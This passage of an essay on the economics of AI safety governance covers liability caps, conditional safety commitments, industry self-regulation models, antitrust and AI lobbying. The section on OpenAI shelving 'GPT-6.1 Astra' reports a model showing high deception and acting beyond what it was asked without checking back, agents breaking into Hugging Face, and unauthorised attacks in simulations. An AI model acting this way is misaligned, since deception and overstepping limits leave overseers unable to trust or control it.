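Correia da Fonseca and his colleagues also tried about 1.2 million starting mixtures of users and developers. In 38.6% of them, developers ended up careless and users adopted nothing. In a second version, where people occasionally tried a strategy at random, the market could recover. Media pressure failed when reporting was too inaccurate, or when reporting or safety cost too much.

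The press has changed AI companies' behaviour before. In the paper's example, the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI, and the company then removed them. But the paper acknowledges that its model covers only harm to the person using the product. Someone who buys an AI system because it is good at hacking isn't the one harmed, and won't stop buying it because a newspaper calls it dangerous.

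Lawsuits can help victims, but a company can't pay more than it has. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe because it would bankrupt them anyway. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 billion because it can't lose more than $500 billion. It would not spend $10 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent five times that much in expected harm to the public.

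Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, but Thomas notes that the entire private insurance pool for nuclear power offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Insurers have recently reduced companies' cyber risks, though mostly by insisting on basic measures such as timely software updates. Customers and courts therefore probably reward developers fairly well for avoiding ordinary faults, but poorly for avoiding the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

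### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have said fairly openly that competition affects their safety commitments. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

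In the repeated game, the threat to follow a careless rival keeps both developers cautious, so a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival does isn't necessarily cynical. The threat works only if rivals don't want OpenAI to relax and OpenAI can tell what safeguards they have. If OpenAI wrongly decides that a rival has been careless and relaxes its own safeguards, it may lead the rival to do the same.

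The danger grows with the number of developers. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of a careless release in a given year. The chance of at least one such release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If every developer had a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release, and used it at once, there would also be a 41% chance that all five relaxed their safeguards. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's limits how far it could relax them, but a rival's lapse could still make both companies less safe.

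According to Thomas, Anthropic in 2026 abandoned a safety guarantee for new models that had been the strongest in the industry. The company said it didn't think it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice, which goes further than the evidence, because a company can always accept losing customers. However, Anthropic's explanation almost exactly matches the reasoning of a cautious developer that expects to earn 0.

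A developer could also make a conditional promise in the other direction, committing to a stricter standard that takes effect once its main rivals adopt it. No developer would then have to be cautious alone, and each one that signed would make it easier for the next to sign. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, which could become a promise of this kind. Getting everyone to agree is harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman presented three industry proposals for pacing AI development to OpenAI's employees, and suggests that developers are unlikely to settle on one easily.

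### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is the best counterexample to the simple game. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

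Scrapping Astra 6.1 lost OpenAI a new product just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Jackson points out that investors had already been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes a stunt less likely.

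But OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and state attorneys general were investigating. TechSpot reports that the company had announced in August that it was slowing development, just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't. Another incident would have been extremely damaging, so d may have been well above 2. Caution would then have served OpenAI's own interests as well as safety, and we can't tell from one decision which motive mattered more.

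OpenAI also gave up less by delaying than it would have by abandoning the work. It said it would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, although the UK's AI Security Institute reported, the same day, that the model made unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI had also asked other developers to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described this campaign three weeks earlier. The game predicts such a campaign from a developer that wants to be cautious but doesn't want to be alone. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it, because trailing rivals have large incentives to ignore similar results. The shelving shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept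 the disadvantages of caution, but it is weak evidence of what a developer in fourth place would do.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Two American industries tried to solve this problem themselves after disasters, with very different results.

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association later required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes for safety and the environment. For its first decade or so, the programme had no independent inspections and no real punishment for members that ignored the codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members were dirtier than average before the programme started, and afterwards they improved more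 slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox couldn't assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Membership was most attractive to companies with something to hide, because it gave them a respectable label whether or not they did the work.

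The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that operated an American nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams, which include engineers borrowed from other operators, to inspect each plant. Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO graded the plants and showed the results to the assembled chief executives at a closed meeting. Poor grades could also mean higher insurance premiums.

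INPO could go further when a company ignored its criticism. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO had this influence partly because the Commission backed it and could close a plant.

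Rees's title refers to the industry's belief that one more serious accident could finish nuclear power everywhere. This shared fate helps explain why the companies paid for inspectors, but it would not have made each plant careful without them. Suppose 100 companies would split the $10 billion cost of an accident equally. One company can save $20 million by cutting maintenance, which adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident. The added risk costs the industry $100 million on average, but only $1 million of that falls on the company that made the cut. That company will therefore cut maintenance, and the other 99 will be willing to pay for someone to stop it.

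After Bhopal, chemical companies also bore some of the consequences of one another's accidents. But unlike the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), their self-regulation program, Responsible Care, had no way to stop a company from operating unsafely. This comparison slightly overstates INPO's effect, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Most electricity companies were also local monopolies then, so they could share safety methods without losing customers to one another.

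With only five frontier developers, each would bear $20 million of the $100 million in this example, so shared fate ought to be stronger. But they compete for customers, and a rival's accident can be good for business, as the users who threatened to leave for Anthropic suggest. How much developers share one another's fate depends largely on how governments respond. Rivals may gain if a disaster leads to an investigation of one company, but if it leads to a pause for all of them, they have a strong reason to check one another's work.

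### An industry regulator under federal supervision

Several people have proposed a body for AI developers that would resemble the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) but have legal force. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms must join to trade securities, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules.

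Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an AI version in April 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a similar plan, which Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Companies had objected to the improvised controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer, and Bessent's plan would have given them more certainty.

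*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body whose rules would bind every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations. Its staff would audit models from training onwards, including those a developer uses only internally. Independent governors would narrowly outnumber industry ones on its board. A charge on computing providers would fund the body, including salaries of around $1 million for engineers, which government agencies can't normally offer. A federal agency would approve every rule and could write its own if the body failed to act.

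| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by the trade association | Every nuclear operator | Voluntary | Required by law |
| Who inspects | No outside body | INPO's teams | Nobody | The body's own staff |
| Cost of a bad result | Very little | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, possible federal action | None | Extra tests, fines or suspension of a model |

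The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, shares information on risks. All the major American developers except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. It has no inspections or sanctions, so it looks more like Responsible Care than INPO.

Mandatory membership matters because it applies the same penalty to every developer, so a cautious developer need not fear being the only one to act cautiously. Suspension could also be a large enough penalty to deter violations. If a model earns $10 million a day, a week's suspension costs its developer $70 million. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $21 million, which is just enough to deter the $20 million violation in the earlier examples.

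Rivals may also make useful inspectors. Thomas expects that some developer will always gain from strict enforcement of a given rule, because rules burden some companies more than others. However, five or ten members could agree to enforce the rules leniently against one another. Such a bargain is easier to keep among a few companies that meet constantly, for the same reason that they can sustain caution in the repeated game. The independent governors and the supervising agency would have to break it up. Incumbents would also have reason to seek rules that hurt newcomers.

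Critics disagree about who would end up in charge. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) allows such bodies a narrow role but argues that they can't replace public oversight. A Cato Institute critique warns instead that the government would gradually take over, as the SEC did with financial bodies when it moved "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". The nuclear example suggests that the threat of government intervention is necessary. INPO's inspectors had influence because a plant that ignored them could expect stricter scrutiny from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

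Foreign developers are harder to include. Thomas would make them follow the rules without giving them a vote, and would stop American cloud companies from hosting models that failed. He concedes that determined individuals would still get these models, but expects the rules to cover most business use. That would reduce a careless foreign rival's advantage in the American market, but not elsewhere.

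The Trump administration circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it got no further. The September accord, which came instead, creates no body that could suspend a model.

### What competitors may agree on

American antitrust law would be another obstacle for developers that wanted to build such a body themselves. It forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise by all of them to delay their next models restricts output. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule by which a national society of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

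There is a good reason for this strictness. The first game shows that both developers gain when both are cautious, but it leaves out their customers. Two companies could agree to keep selling last year's models, save billions on computing power, and claim they did it for safety. An outsider would struggle to tell that agreement from one sincerely meant to improve safety.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the kinds of cooperation that fear of antitrust law might discourage:

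- testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a pilot exercise in 2025;
- sharing safety methods, incidents and near misses;
- pooling computing power for safety research;
- developing common standards;
- agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

The legal risk of cooperating on safety varies a great deal. Telling a rival about a security hole barely affects competition, while a joint pause directly limits what customers can buy. Even a small risk may lead a cautious legal department to block cooperation. The federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors, in place since 2000, lapsed in 2024. Anthropic asked that year for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

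Developers can do some of this without an agreement. Competition law mainly targets agreements, so a developer that publishes its own standard and decides alone to wait for its rivals faces much less legal risk than one that signs a joint promise. This favours the tacit caution of the repeated game, but that caution fails when developers think the race is nearly over.

A firmer agreement between developers would probably need government support. Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception into the law that creates the new regulator. He suggests that, until then, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt from antitrust law. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on standards "with or without government support". Without that support, the companies can probably agree on how to test whether a model is dangerous, but they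 would take a larger legal risk by agreeing not to release one that is.

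## Lobbying for weaker, different or stricter rules

American antitrust law generally leaves competitors free to lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition among them. Developers that would risk antitrust liability by agreeing to delay their models can therefore ask legislators to require the delay, and others can lobby against it.

A company that cares only about money lobbies against a rule when it expects to save more than it spends. If S is the saving from a weaker rule, π the chance that lobbying succeeds and L the cost of lobbying, the company lobbies when π × S > L. In the earlier example, a $3 million campaign had an even chance of replacing a $10 million safety test with a $2 million one. The expected saving was ½ × $8 million = $4 million, which is $1 million more than the campaign cost.

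That calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise obey the rule. A developer that plans to ignore a rule gains little from weakening it, so developers may lobby little where enforcement is weak. The table shows how the outcome changes as the expected penalty rises, with costs in millions of dollars. If lobbying fails, the developer either runs the full test or skips it, whichever costs less.

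| Expected penalty for skipping a test | Cost of complying | Cost of defecting | Average cost of lobbying first | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | Defects |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 7 | Defects |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | Lobbies |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 9 | Lobbies |

Tougher enforcement leads a developer that would have defected to lobby instead once the expected penalty passes $8 million. If the developer pays for only one campaign and a win keeps the weaker rule in force for five years, that threshold falls to $3.2 million a year, and lobbying beats complying whenever the chance of success is above 7.5%.

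A legislature that raises fines should expect more lobbying, but this isn't an argument for weak enforcement. In the one-year case, the developer runs no test when the expected penalty is $6 million. At $20 million, it runs the full test half the time and the easier test the other half.

### Contests and free riders

The chance of success also depends on how much the other side spends. In economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 contest model, two sides spend x and y to win a prize, and the side that spends x wins with probability x/(x + y). Spending more improves a side's chances but doesn't guarantee a win if the other side spends anything.

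Each side spends until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. For a side that spends x and values winning at V, that happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1, where y is the other side's spending. If both sides value winning equally, x = y and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, so x = V/4. *Strategically equivalent contests* explains that this is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises. If winning a dispute over a rule is worth $100 million to both a developer and the campaigners opposing it, each side spends $25 million and wins half the time, just as it would if each had spent $1 million.

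Total lobbying spending equals half the value of the prize, but a side made up of several companies may spend much less because its members free ride. If five developers would each save $20 million from a weaker rule, each weighs another dollar of lobbying against its own $20 million and ignores the $80 million the others would save. In this model, the five together spend only as much as a single company with $20 million at stake.

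| Developers' side | Campaigners' side | Developers spend | Campaigners spend | Developers win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, $100 million | One group, $100 million | $25 million | $25 million | 50% |
| Five companies, $20 million each | One group, $100 million | $2.8 million | $13.9 million | 17% |
| One company, $100 million | Five groups, $20 million each | $13.9 million | $2.8 million | 83% |
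| Five companies, $20 million each | Five groups, $20 million each | $5 million | $5 million | 50% |

Free riding hurts the public most. A million households with $100 each at stake have $100 million at stake together, but hardly any of them will pay for a lobbyist. Companies can solve the problem with a trade association that charges its members, or one company may have so much at stake that it lobbies whatever the others do. The public mostly depends on rich donors, advocacy groups and companies that happen to want the same rule.

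Real lobbying budgets are usually far smaller than the model predicts. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) describes this as the "Tullock paradox": the costs of seeking a favour are far below its value. One explanation is that money buys less influence than the simple formula assumes. A legislator may already have firm views, or may fear voters more than donors. If doubling a side's spending barely changes its chances, both sides have good reason to spend little, even with billions at stake.

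### More places to lobby

Adding an overseer can discourage lobbying, even though it gives a developer another body to lobby. Suppose a state requires a $10 million test, and a developer could spend $3 million on a campaign with an even chance of weakening the rule, which would save it $8 million. The expected saving is $4 million, so the developer lobbies. Now suppose a second state requires the same test, and running it once satisfies both. Weakening the rule in one state saves nothing while the other still requires the test. If the developer has an even chance in each state, it wins in both a quarter of the time, so its expected saving falls to $2 million. Campaigning in both states costs $6 million, or $4.5 million on average if it gives up after losing in the first, so the developer complies instead.

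The protection is weaker when states copy one another. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to reduce the reporting duties and penalties in the RAISE Act before she signed it, which brought it closer to California's law. Developers had less to argue for in New York because California's milder law was already a model.

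A developer can also lobby for a federal law that overrides state rules. Suppose three states require the test, and weakening the rule in all three would save the developer $8 million a year for five years, or $40 million. Lobbying state by state has a 12.5% chance of winning in all three, so its expected saving is $5 million, but it costs an average of $5.25 million even if the developer stops at its first defeat. A $10 million campaign for a federal law with a 30% chance of success would be worthwhile, because its expected saving is $12 million. Adding states therefore discourages lobbying in each one but makes federal preemption more valuable.

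### Why a company might ask for rules

Developers sometimes spend money lobbying for stricter rules. One possible reason is that the rules would hurt their rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. A small developer can't afford it and closes, and its customers move to a large developer, which makes an extra $30 million a year in profit from them. After subtracting the cost of the rule, the large developer is $20 million a year better off.

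Such a company will find sincere allies useful. Bruce Yandle, an economist formerly at the Federal Trade Commission, named this kind of alliance after Baptists and bootleggers, who both wanted American states to ban Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists objected to drinking, and bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed. Politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public while serving both groups. Bootleggers' support doesn't make the Baptists' argument wrong, but bootleggers may quietly influence the details of the law.

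A company may also want a law that makes its competitors pay for precautions it already pays for. If it spends $10 million a year on testing and a rival spends nothing, a testing requirement costs it nothing extra and removes the rival's advantage. In the earlier race between two developers, a cautious company with a careless rival earned 0. A large enough penalty made both companies cautious and raised the first company's payoff to 3. This motive is selfish, but the rules it leads companies to support may well be good for the public.

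Finally, the people who run the company may believe that the technology is dangerous. The same person can have all of these motives, and a developer's public statements won't show which ones it is acting on, since every company will say it cares about safety. The developer's choices when the motives conflict are better evidence.

| Motive | Rules the company should prefer | Evidence against this motive |
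|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | High fixed costs that small firms can't avoid | It supports exemptions for smaller rivals |
| Binding rivals to its own practice | Duties it already meets | It supports duties it doesn't yet meet |
| Conviction | Whatever reduces the danger, even at a cost to itself | It opposes useful rules that would cost it more than its rivals |

Private requests for amendments and internal emails that emerge in a lawsuit would be especially informative about a developer's motives. It would also help to see whether its position changes with its circumstances. A developer that supports strict rules while it leads and opposes them after falling behind probably wasn't acting from conviction.

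Anthropic attracts the most suspicion because it campaigns hardest for regulation. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some members of Congress suspect the company of using safety to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, made the general argument: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

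California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, doesn't fit well with the accusation that large companies back regulation to drive out start-ups, because its heaviest duties fall only on large developers. Anthropic's support fits better with a motive of binding rivals, since the law requires other large developers to publish a safety framework and Anthropic already had. The company's decision to abandon its strongest safety guarantee because competitors had made no similar promise also fits that motive. None of this rules out conviction, which would lead a company to want the same law.

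Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. He worries more about other groups that might try to influence a central AI regulator, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose work AI threatens.

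### Money, expertise and information

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it supervises more than the public. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His explanation, which resembles the free-riding problem, is that a few companies with a lot to gain can organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little, and that politicians need the companies' money and votes.

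Companies can influence policy without buying anyone's support. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about how the AI industry influences American policy. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers take up.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
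|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried about weak rules, missing rules, and rules that put too much emphasis on some goals. The counts measure these concerns, not how much any channel has changed a law.

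Lobbying can be useful because regulators need what the companies know. Nobody outside a developer can tell how its unreleased models behave unless the developer shares them, and a rule written without that knowledge may be expensive and useless. A company that tells an official this is lobbying, but it may be right. However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to dominant companies that "are not disinterested".

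In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. Their study tested part of a common fear, that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

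This is good evidence against a flood of citations from industry, but companies can also inform officials through private briefings and unpublished test results, which the study can't count. A short comment from the company that trained the model may also have more influence than a university's long list of references. Tran and colleagues note that earlier research found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. They also cite an analysis of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text, so agencies often acknowledge an argument and then reject it.

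Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and civil society, with funding that doesn't come from industry. An agency with its own specialists can still listen to developers, but is more likely to notice what they leave out.

### Lenders that lobbied before the financial crisis

Banking offers better data than AI because American companies have had to disclose their federal lobbying since the 1990s, and mortgage lenders must report the loans they make. Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matched the two sets of records for almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas from 1999 to 2007. They separated lobbying on mortgage lending and securitisation (selling loans on to investors) from lobbying on other financial subjects.

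Lenders that lobbied on mortgage issues made riskier loans. The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's annual income, and this ratio was 0.15 (about 8% of the average) higher at lenders that lobbied, after allowing for local conditions and some differences between lenders. When a lender spent more on lobbying, it securitised a larger share of its loans and expanded its lending faster.

The consequences appeared in 2008, when the proportion of borrowers behind on their payments was almost 1.5 percentage points higher where lobbying lenders had gained market share one standard deviation faster. Lobbying lenders' stocks did especially badly when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, then gained 27% more than expected when the government announced its bailout program. These lenders were also about seven percentage points more likely to get bailout money, which fewer than 1% of lenders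 received.

Igan and colleagues acknowledge that risky lenders might simply be more likely to lobby, and they don't claim to have proved that lobbying caused the risky loans. But two other tests make the connection harder to dismiss. Lenders that lobbied only on unrelated financial subjects did not make loans with higher ratios, so a general tendency to lobby doesn't explain the result. And when states passed laws against predatory lending, lenders that spent more on lobbying tightened their standards more than others did. Those laws seem to have constrained them most, which would explain why they fought similar federal rules.

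From 1999 to 2006, 93% of bills in Congress to tighten regulation never became law. Most bills of every kind fail, so this figure alone is weak evidence about lobbying.

Igan and colleagues also estimated the effect of free riding. Among lenders that already made risky loans in 1999, those that lobbied later had loan-to-income ratios 0.14 higher than those that didn't. Since the same rules applied to both, the researchers attribute this gap to favours for particular lenders, such as lighter supervision or the hope of a bailout. Among lenders that never lobbied, the risky ones had ratios 0.16 higher than the cautious ones, which they attribute to free riding on lax rules that others had lobbied for. The two gaps are nearly equal, which suggests that lobbying benefited the lender that did it about as much as it benefited free riders. These estimates assume that the risky lenders were otherwise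 alike, so they are only approximate.

### Do regulators punish lobbying banks less?

A company can lobby the people who enforce a rule as well as those who write it. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that American banks that lobbied were 44.7% less likely to face severe enforcement actions, such as formal orders to stop an unsafe practice.

That would greatly weaken deterrence. In the earlier inspection game, a 25% chance of losing $40 million was just enough to deter a violation worth $10 million. Cutting that chance by 44.7% would leave 13.8%, so the loss would have to rise to about $72 million to deter the same violation.

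Banks that expect trouble may be more likely to hire lobbyists, which would hide some of the benefit of lobbying. Healthy banks may also have more money to spend on lobbying, which would exaggerate the benefit. Lambert's 2015 working paper of the same name, covering 1999 to 2012, deals with this partly by using a bank's distance from Washington and its initial number of offices. Both affect how easily a bank can lobby, and Lambert argues that neither should otherwise affect how regulators treat it. That is plausible for distance but less so for offices, because regulators may treat a large bank differently whether or not it lobbies. The paper also found that lobbyists who had once worked in public office were more effective.

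Lambert concludes that the evidence on why lobbying banks were punished less fits capture better than it fits lobbying giving regulators useful information, though information may have played some part. If the banks had convinced regulators that they were safer than they looked, they should have done well afterwards. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert's Cato Institute summary of the published study, reports that their risk of default was 12% higher and their return on assets was almost 50% lower.

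Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2020), in *Lobbying and Enforcement*, defend the more innocent explanation. They start from the puzzle that if only guilty banks need to lobby an enforcer, lobbying reveals guilt, and a sensible regulator would investigate every bank that does it. In their extension of Becker's model, a bank can pay to show the regulator how much harm its violation does. The regulator promises to spare the least harmful banks that lobby, and spends the time it saves on the rest. If the regulator wants what is best for the public, lobbying then never makes the public worse off. If the regulator instead has to catch a certain number of offenders, lobbying can do harm, because the regulator gains by encouraging violations it can then detect.

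The paper tested this on 173 large bank holding companies and their subsidiaries. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions against subsidiaries of well-governed parent companies and more against subsidiaries of badly governed ones. An honest regulator using lobbying as information might produce this pattern if good governance really means that a bank's violations are less harmful. But the paper also cites research that links good governance to more risk-taking, so using governance to measure harm is open to doubt.

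Both studies can be partly right, since an average across all banks may hide large differences among them. Lambert's study has wider coverage, and its finding that lobbying banks later performed badly is hard to explain if regulators had learned something reassuring about them. For AI, this suggests recording every contact between a developer and the officials who enforce the law. Outsiders could then check whether companies that frequently meet officials face fewer investigations, and whether they also have fewer incidents.

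### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a much stricter frontier AI bill in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down and to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

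Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report. The companies' public positions changed along with the bill.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements |
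| Google | Opposed it | No clear public position |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No clear public position |

Most of this fits the simple lobbying model's prediction that companies fight a rule harder when it would cost them more. Musk's support for SB 1047 is the exception. He had warned about AI for years and was also suing OpenAI, so conviction and rivalry could both explain his support.

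Lobbying also affected SB 53. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that the technology industry lobbied before the bill was weakened, losing safety and liability provisions. But lobbying does not explain the whole change from SB 1047. After vetoing that bill, Newsom asked a group of academic experts for advice, and their report favoured transparency and ways to verify companies' claims. SB 53 follows much of that advice. The experts and the companies wanted some of the same things, so it is hard to tell whose arguments shaped the bill.

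### Lobbying in Washington

Frontier developers are spending more on federal lobbying as the federal government takes more interest in them. The table combines data from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
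| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Almost $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, more than any other big technology company (Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That brought its nine-month total to about $19 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia each set a record that quarter, spending almost $6 million combined, according to 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the rise to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation.

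Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Across all clients, Washington's lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

These totals are a poor measure of who opposes safety rules. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic's first-quarter spending more than quadrupled from a year earlier, but the company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and its filing listed defence procurement. The June export controls gave it another reason to lobby, whatever its view of SB 53.

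The amounts are also small. In the simple Tullock contest, a company that spends $3.5 million on lobbying, as Anthropic did in the first half of the year, would be competing for a prize worth $14 million. Keeping its best models on the market was worth far more than that.

### The midterm elections

Companies and their executives could also influence the rules through elections. In the 2026 midterms, two rival networks of super PACs fought over AI. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they don't coordinate with the candidates.

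Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among its biggest donors. Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). That condition may matter less than it appears to, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

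The networks disagreed less than their advertising suggested. CNBC reported that both supported some safeguards, including protection for children online. Public First was more supportive of state laws, but its head said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By Sledge's count, they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a slightly higher total. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters are unlikely to have been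 rejecting the issue.

By then Leading the Future supported the final, weaker RAISE Act. According to CNBC, it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. Spending $8 million to keep one person out of a 435-member House looks wasteful unless the aim was to warn other legislators. A fine on one paper mill made its neighbours more careful, and one legislator's defeat might likewise make colleagues more cautious about writing a bill.

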